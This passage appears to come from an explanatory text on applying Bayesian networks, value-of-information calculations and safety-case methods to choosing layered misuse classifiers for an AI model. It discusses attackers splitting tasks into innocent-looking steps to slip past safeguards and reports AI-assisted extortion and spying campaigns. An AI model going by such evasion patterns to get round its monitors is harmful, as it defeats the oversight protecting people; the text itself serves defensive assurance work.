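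The analysis fails if nobody can rule out a defeater that would change the choice. A challenge that finds nothing is reassuring only if the challengers recorded what they tried. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building safety cases, ties confidence to the number and severity of the defeaters considered and eliminated. The number alone is a poor guide, because eliminating ten trivial defeaters is easier than eliminating one serious one.

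### Seven tests of validity

Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013), in *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, address networks for which no complete data exist. Their own came from managers and staff at Australian airports and modelled how arriving passengers pass through the terminal. They borrowed seven tests from psychometrics, the field that tries to measure things like intelligence that nobody can observe directly. The examples in the table apply them to safeguards:

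| Type of validity | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Does the network fit with established research? | It contradicts work on redundant systems, and nobody can explain why |
| Face | Does it look right to experts? | Experts who did not build it would draw different arrows |
| Content | Does it include everything relevant and nothing else? | T has no state for tasks that attackers split into innocent-looking steps |
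| Concurrent | Do its parts match the same parts of related networks? | Two networks give B different miss rates on the same attempts |
| Convergent | Does it resemble models of similar systems? | Models of paired pumps include common causes, but this one has none |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from models of different systems? | The same graph and tables would serve equally well for spam filters |
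| Predictive | Does it behave as the real system does? | Adding a safeguard that misses everything lowers the joint miss rate |

Many teams check a network only by asking the experts who built it whether they agree with it. Pitchforth and Mengersen consider this a weak test, because experts rarely disagree with their own judgement. They recommend asking a separate group of experts, for example by showing them several plausible networks and asking them to pick out the correct one.

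They also warn that the tests seldom give a clear pass or fail, so their results have to be weighed together. For AI safeguards, the predictive test deserves the most weight, because few related networks exist for comparison and a network could pass the other six tests even if its joint miss rate were wrong by a factor of three.

### What a measurement is worth

Some doubts will remain after these checks, and the developer has to decide which are worth resolving. The value of information is the expected loss of the best choice now, minus the average expected loss if the developer chose after seeing the new evidence.

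Perfect information sets the upper limit. If the developer could learn for certain whether the common cause exists, it would deploy A and B if not, with a loss of 17, and the full set if so, with a loss of 25.6:

value of perfect information = 19.7 − (0.9 × 17 + 0.1 × 25.6) = 1.84 per serious attempt.

No test of this question alone can be worth more than that to this decision. To value a real test, the developer works out in advance what it would do after each possible result. With 200 labelled attempts, four joint misses would leave the credence in the common cause at 0.065, below the break-even point, while five would raise it to 0.20. The developer would therefore add C after five or more. That result has a probability of 88% if the common cause exists and 7% if it doesn't, so

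value of the test = 0.1 × 0.88 × 18.4 − 0.9 × 0.07 × 3.2 = 1.4.

The first term is the saving from adding C when it is needed, and the second is the waste from adding it after a false alarm. Other sizes of test give:

| Labelled attempts | Joint misses needed to add C | Value per serious attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 3 | 1.07 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.41 |
| 400 | 10 | 1.69 |
| Perfect information | – | 1.84 |

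The developer pays for a test once but benefits from it on every later attempt. If the developer expects 1,000 serious attempts during the deployment, a 200-attempt test is worth about 1,400, and doubling its size adds only about 275. At an invented cost of 3 per labelled attempt, each batch of 200 would cost 600, which is well below the value of the first batch but more than the second would add.

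Information is worth most near the break-even point. At a credence of 0.148, perfect information would be worth 2.7. At 0.50, where the developer is most uncertain, it would be worth only 1.6, because the developer would already choose the full set and could save at most the 3.2 wasted on it. Learning C's exact miss rate on novel attempts would be worth nothing at a credence of 0.10, because no result would change the choice.

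Di Francesco and colleagues found a similar pattern with the welds. Their classifier correctly identified all 60 test images of one flaw, lack of penetration. Further testing was still worth most for that flaw, because the costs of the alternatives were close. Perfect information was worth up to £5,107 for 100 such images. It was worth nothing for sound welds, because no result was expected to change the best method.

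These values depend on the same credences as the ranking, and on whether the test contains novel attempts in the right proportion. The calculation also leaves out some benefits, such as finding a weakness in A that engineers can fix.

### The dispute over numerical confidence

Some safety engineers distrust this style of argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve techniques for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves, five of them based on Bayesian networks. They reproduced the inventors' examples where possible, then altered them. Nine techniques gave implausible results. Of the other three, two lacked a reproducible worked example, and the third's example was unsuitable for the purpose.

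Bloomfield and Rushby describe some of these results. In one, confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, but confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. In another, averaging the confidence in two claims, one held at 95% and the other at 50%, gave 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each also held at 95%, raised the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. A developer could make the same mistake by letting ten good reports on ordinary attempts outweigh one bad report on novel ones.

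Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that the techniques work. Only two had been assessed empirically, one with 31 master's students and the other through a survey of 21 safety experts who had just watched a presentation. They concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for releasing a critical system.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that many of the failures come from using numbers to judge whether an argument is sound. In their method, reviewers check the logic and deal with defeaters before calculating anything. An argument that relied on an almost certainly incomplete list of hazards would fail at that first stage.

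Even a sound argument can require discouragingly high confidence in each of its parts. Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied two of Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier formulas to a small part of a cybersecurity safety case. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each of seven components, which they thought would be very hard to achieve. They also noted that the claims might depend on the same budget and staff, a dependence the formulas did not represent.

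Bloomfield and Rushby now choose a formula according to how the claims are related. If two independent lines of evidence support the same claim and leave doubts of 5% and 10%, the combined doubt is 0.5%. If the second only repeats what the first covers, the doubt remains at 5%. This is the same multiplication argument, applied to evidence instead of safeguards. For complicated relationships, they recommend a Bayesian network and what-if calculations. In an example with invented probabilities, such calculations pointed to an unreliable method of judging test results. Requiring a more testable specification cut the calculated chance that incorrect software would pass its tests from 33% to 13%.

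One reply to the sceptics is the Bayesian one that a choice implies probabilities even if nobody states them. Here, leaving out C implies a credence in the common cause below 0.148, and a colleague can object to that figure once it is written down. Words can also hide disagreement. Bloomfield and Rushby note that people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently during the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion. But they also note that managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, despite their engineers' serious concerns.

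The reply justifies stating a credence, but it doesn't show that the credence is any good. Graydon and Holloway's demand for experiments is reasonable, and nobody appears to have published such an experiment for decisions about AI safeguards. But unquantified safety cases have a similar weakness. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that organisations adopt them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

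The objection also applies less to a joint miss rate, which testers can check by counting, than to a credence of 0.10 or a claim to be 95% confident in a safety case, which they can't check that way. For numbers like the last two, the developer should report whether its estimate is above or below the break-even point and why, and avoid decimal places that the evidence can't support.

The calculation can also include doubt about the analysis itself. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a formula that averages the risk if the argument is right and the risk if it is wrong, weighted by confidence in the argument. Suppose the developer is 90% confident in its argument that A and B miss independently. The expected harm is 11 if the argument is right, and the developer assumes the worst case of 100 if it is wrong. The overall expected harm is then 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 100 = 19.9, about half of which comes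 from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

### When to reopen the choice

A correlation applies to particular safeguards and a particular mix of attempts, so it can go out of date when either changes. If novel attempts rose from 10% to 30% of the total, the φ between A and B would rise from 0.29 to 0.37 with no change to the classifiers. If an update then made A detect novel attempts as easily as ordinary ones, φ would fall to zero, but only until attackers found another disguise. An update can also raise φ, for instance if the developer rebuilds both classifiers from the same new model.

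Attackers' methods can change quickly. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations within a month. By November, Anthropic had reported a state-sponsored spying campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work with little human direction. A correlation measured on attempts from early 2025 might have been a poor guide to attacks late that year.

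The developer can estimate how long a good test result will last. Suppose 200 tests without a joint miss have lowered the credence in a common cause to 0.0004, and that attackers have a 2% chance each month, a figure made up for illustration, of finding a disguise that works against both classifiers. Without further tests, the credence passes 0.148 in the eighth month. If the monthly chance is 5%, it passes 0.148 in the fourth month.

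If the developer repeats the test every month and adds C whenever a single month's test produces five or more joint misses, it has a 59% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if A and B always miss independently. It should instead start each month with its credence from the month before, raise it slightly to allow for adaptation, and then update it on the new result.

Several observations should reopen the choice between regular tests:

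| Observation | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| Joint misses raise the credence in a common cause above 0.148 | Whether to add C |
| A or B misses far more or far fewer test attempts than before | Its miss rates, and whether the tests still resemble real attacks |
| An attack succeeds with a method that T does not include | The states of T |
| Attackers begin using stolen or purchased vetted accounts | Whether C still misses independently of A and B |
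| The developer or a supplier updates the model or a classifier | Every table and correlation that involves it |
| C becomes cheaper, or a successful attack would do more damage | The break-even points |

Di Francesco and colleagues recommend reviewing a safety case after retraining, a change in operations or an unexpected monitoring result, since any of these can change which option is best. The developer also needs a deadline for acting. The safety case that Barrett, Fox and colleagues studied allows one day to detect a new kind of attack, five days to revise the case and one day to take the model offline. They point out that a developer can't be sure of detecting an attack that nobody has imagined, and suggest emphasizing resilience more.

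Even a hurried review has to allow for uncertainty. *Decision making under uncertainty by trustworthy dynamic bayesian networks* (Roma, Di Maio and Zio, 2026) describes a method for nuclear plant accidents that calculates the uncertainty in a time-stepped Bayesian network's output in real time, before operators choose an action. A developer deciding whether to restrict a model during an attack could similarly check whether the best response stays the same across the plausible inputs.

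### Questions for a reviewer

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that safety documents can look coherent without anyone understanding them, especially when AI helps to write them. They propose testing whether decision-makers can explain, reason about, predict from, challenge and revise the analysis they rely on. They have designed such tests but not yet tried them on anyone. A reviewer of a safeguards network could ask:

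- Which inputs would change the choice, and how close is each to its break-even point?
- Which missing arrows does the ranking depend on, and what evidence supports leaving them out?
- Has anyone counted joint misses on the assembled stack, using attempts that played no part in filling the tables?
- How many of the test attempts were novel, and who devised them?
- Which outsiders tried to refute the analysis, and which of their doubts remain?
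- Did the developer decide before the test which result would change its choice?
- When does the evidence expire, and who has the authority to reopen the decision?
- Can the person approving the release say, without rerunning the network, what the choice would be if the credence in a common cause doubled?
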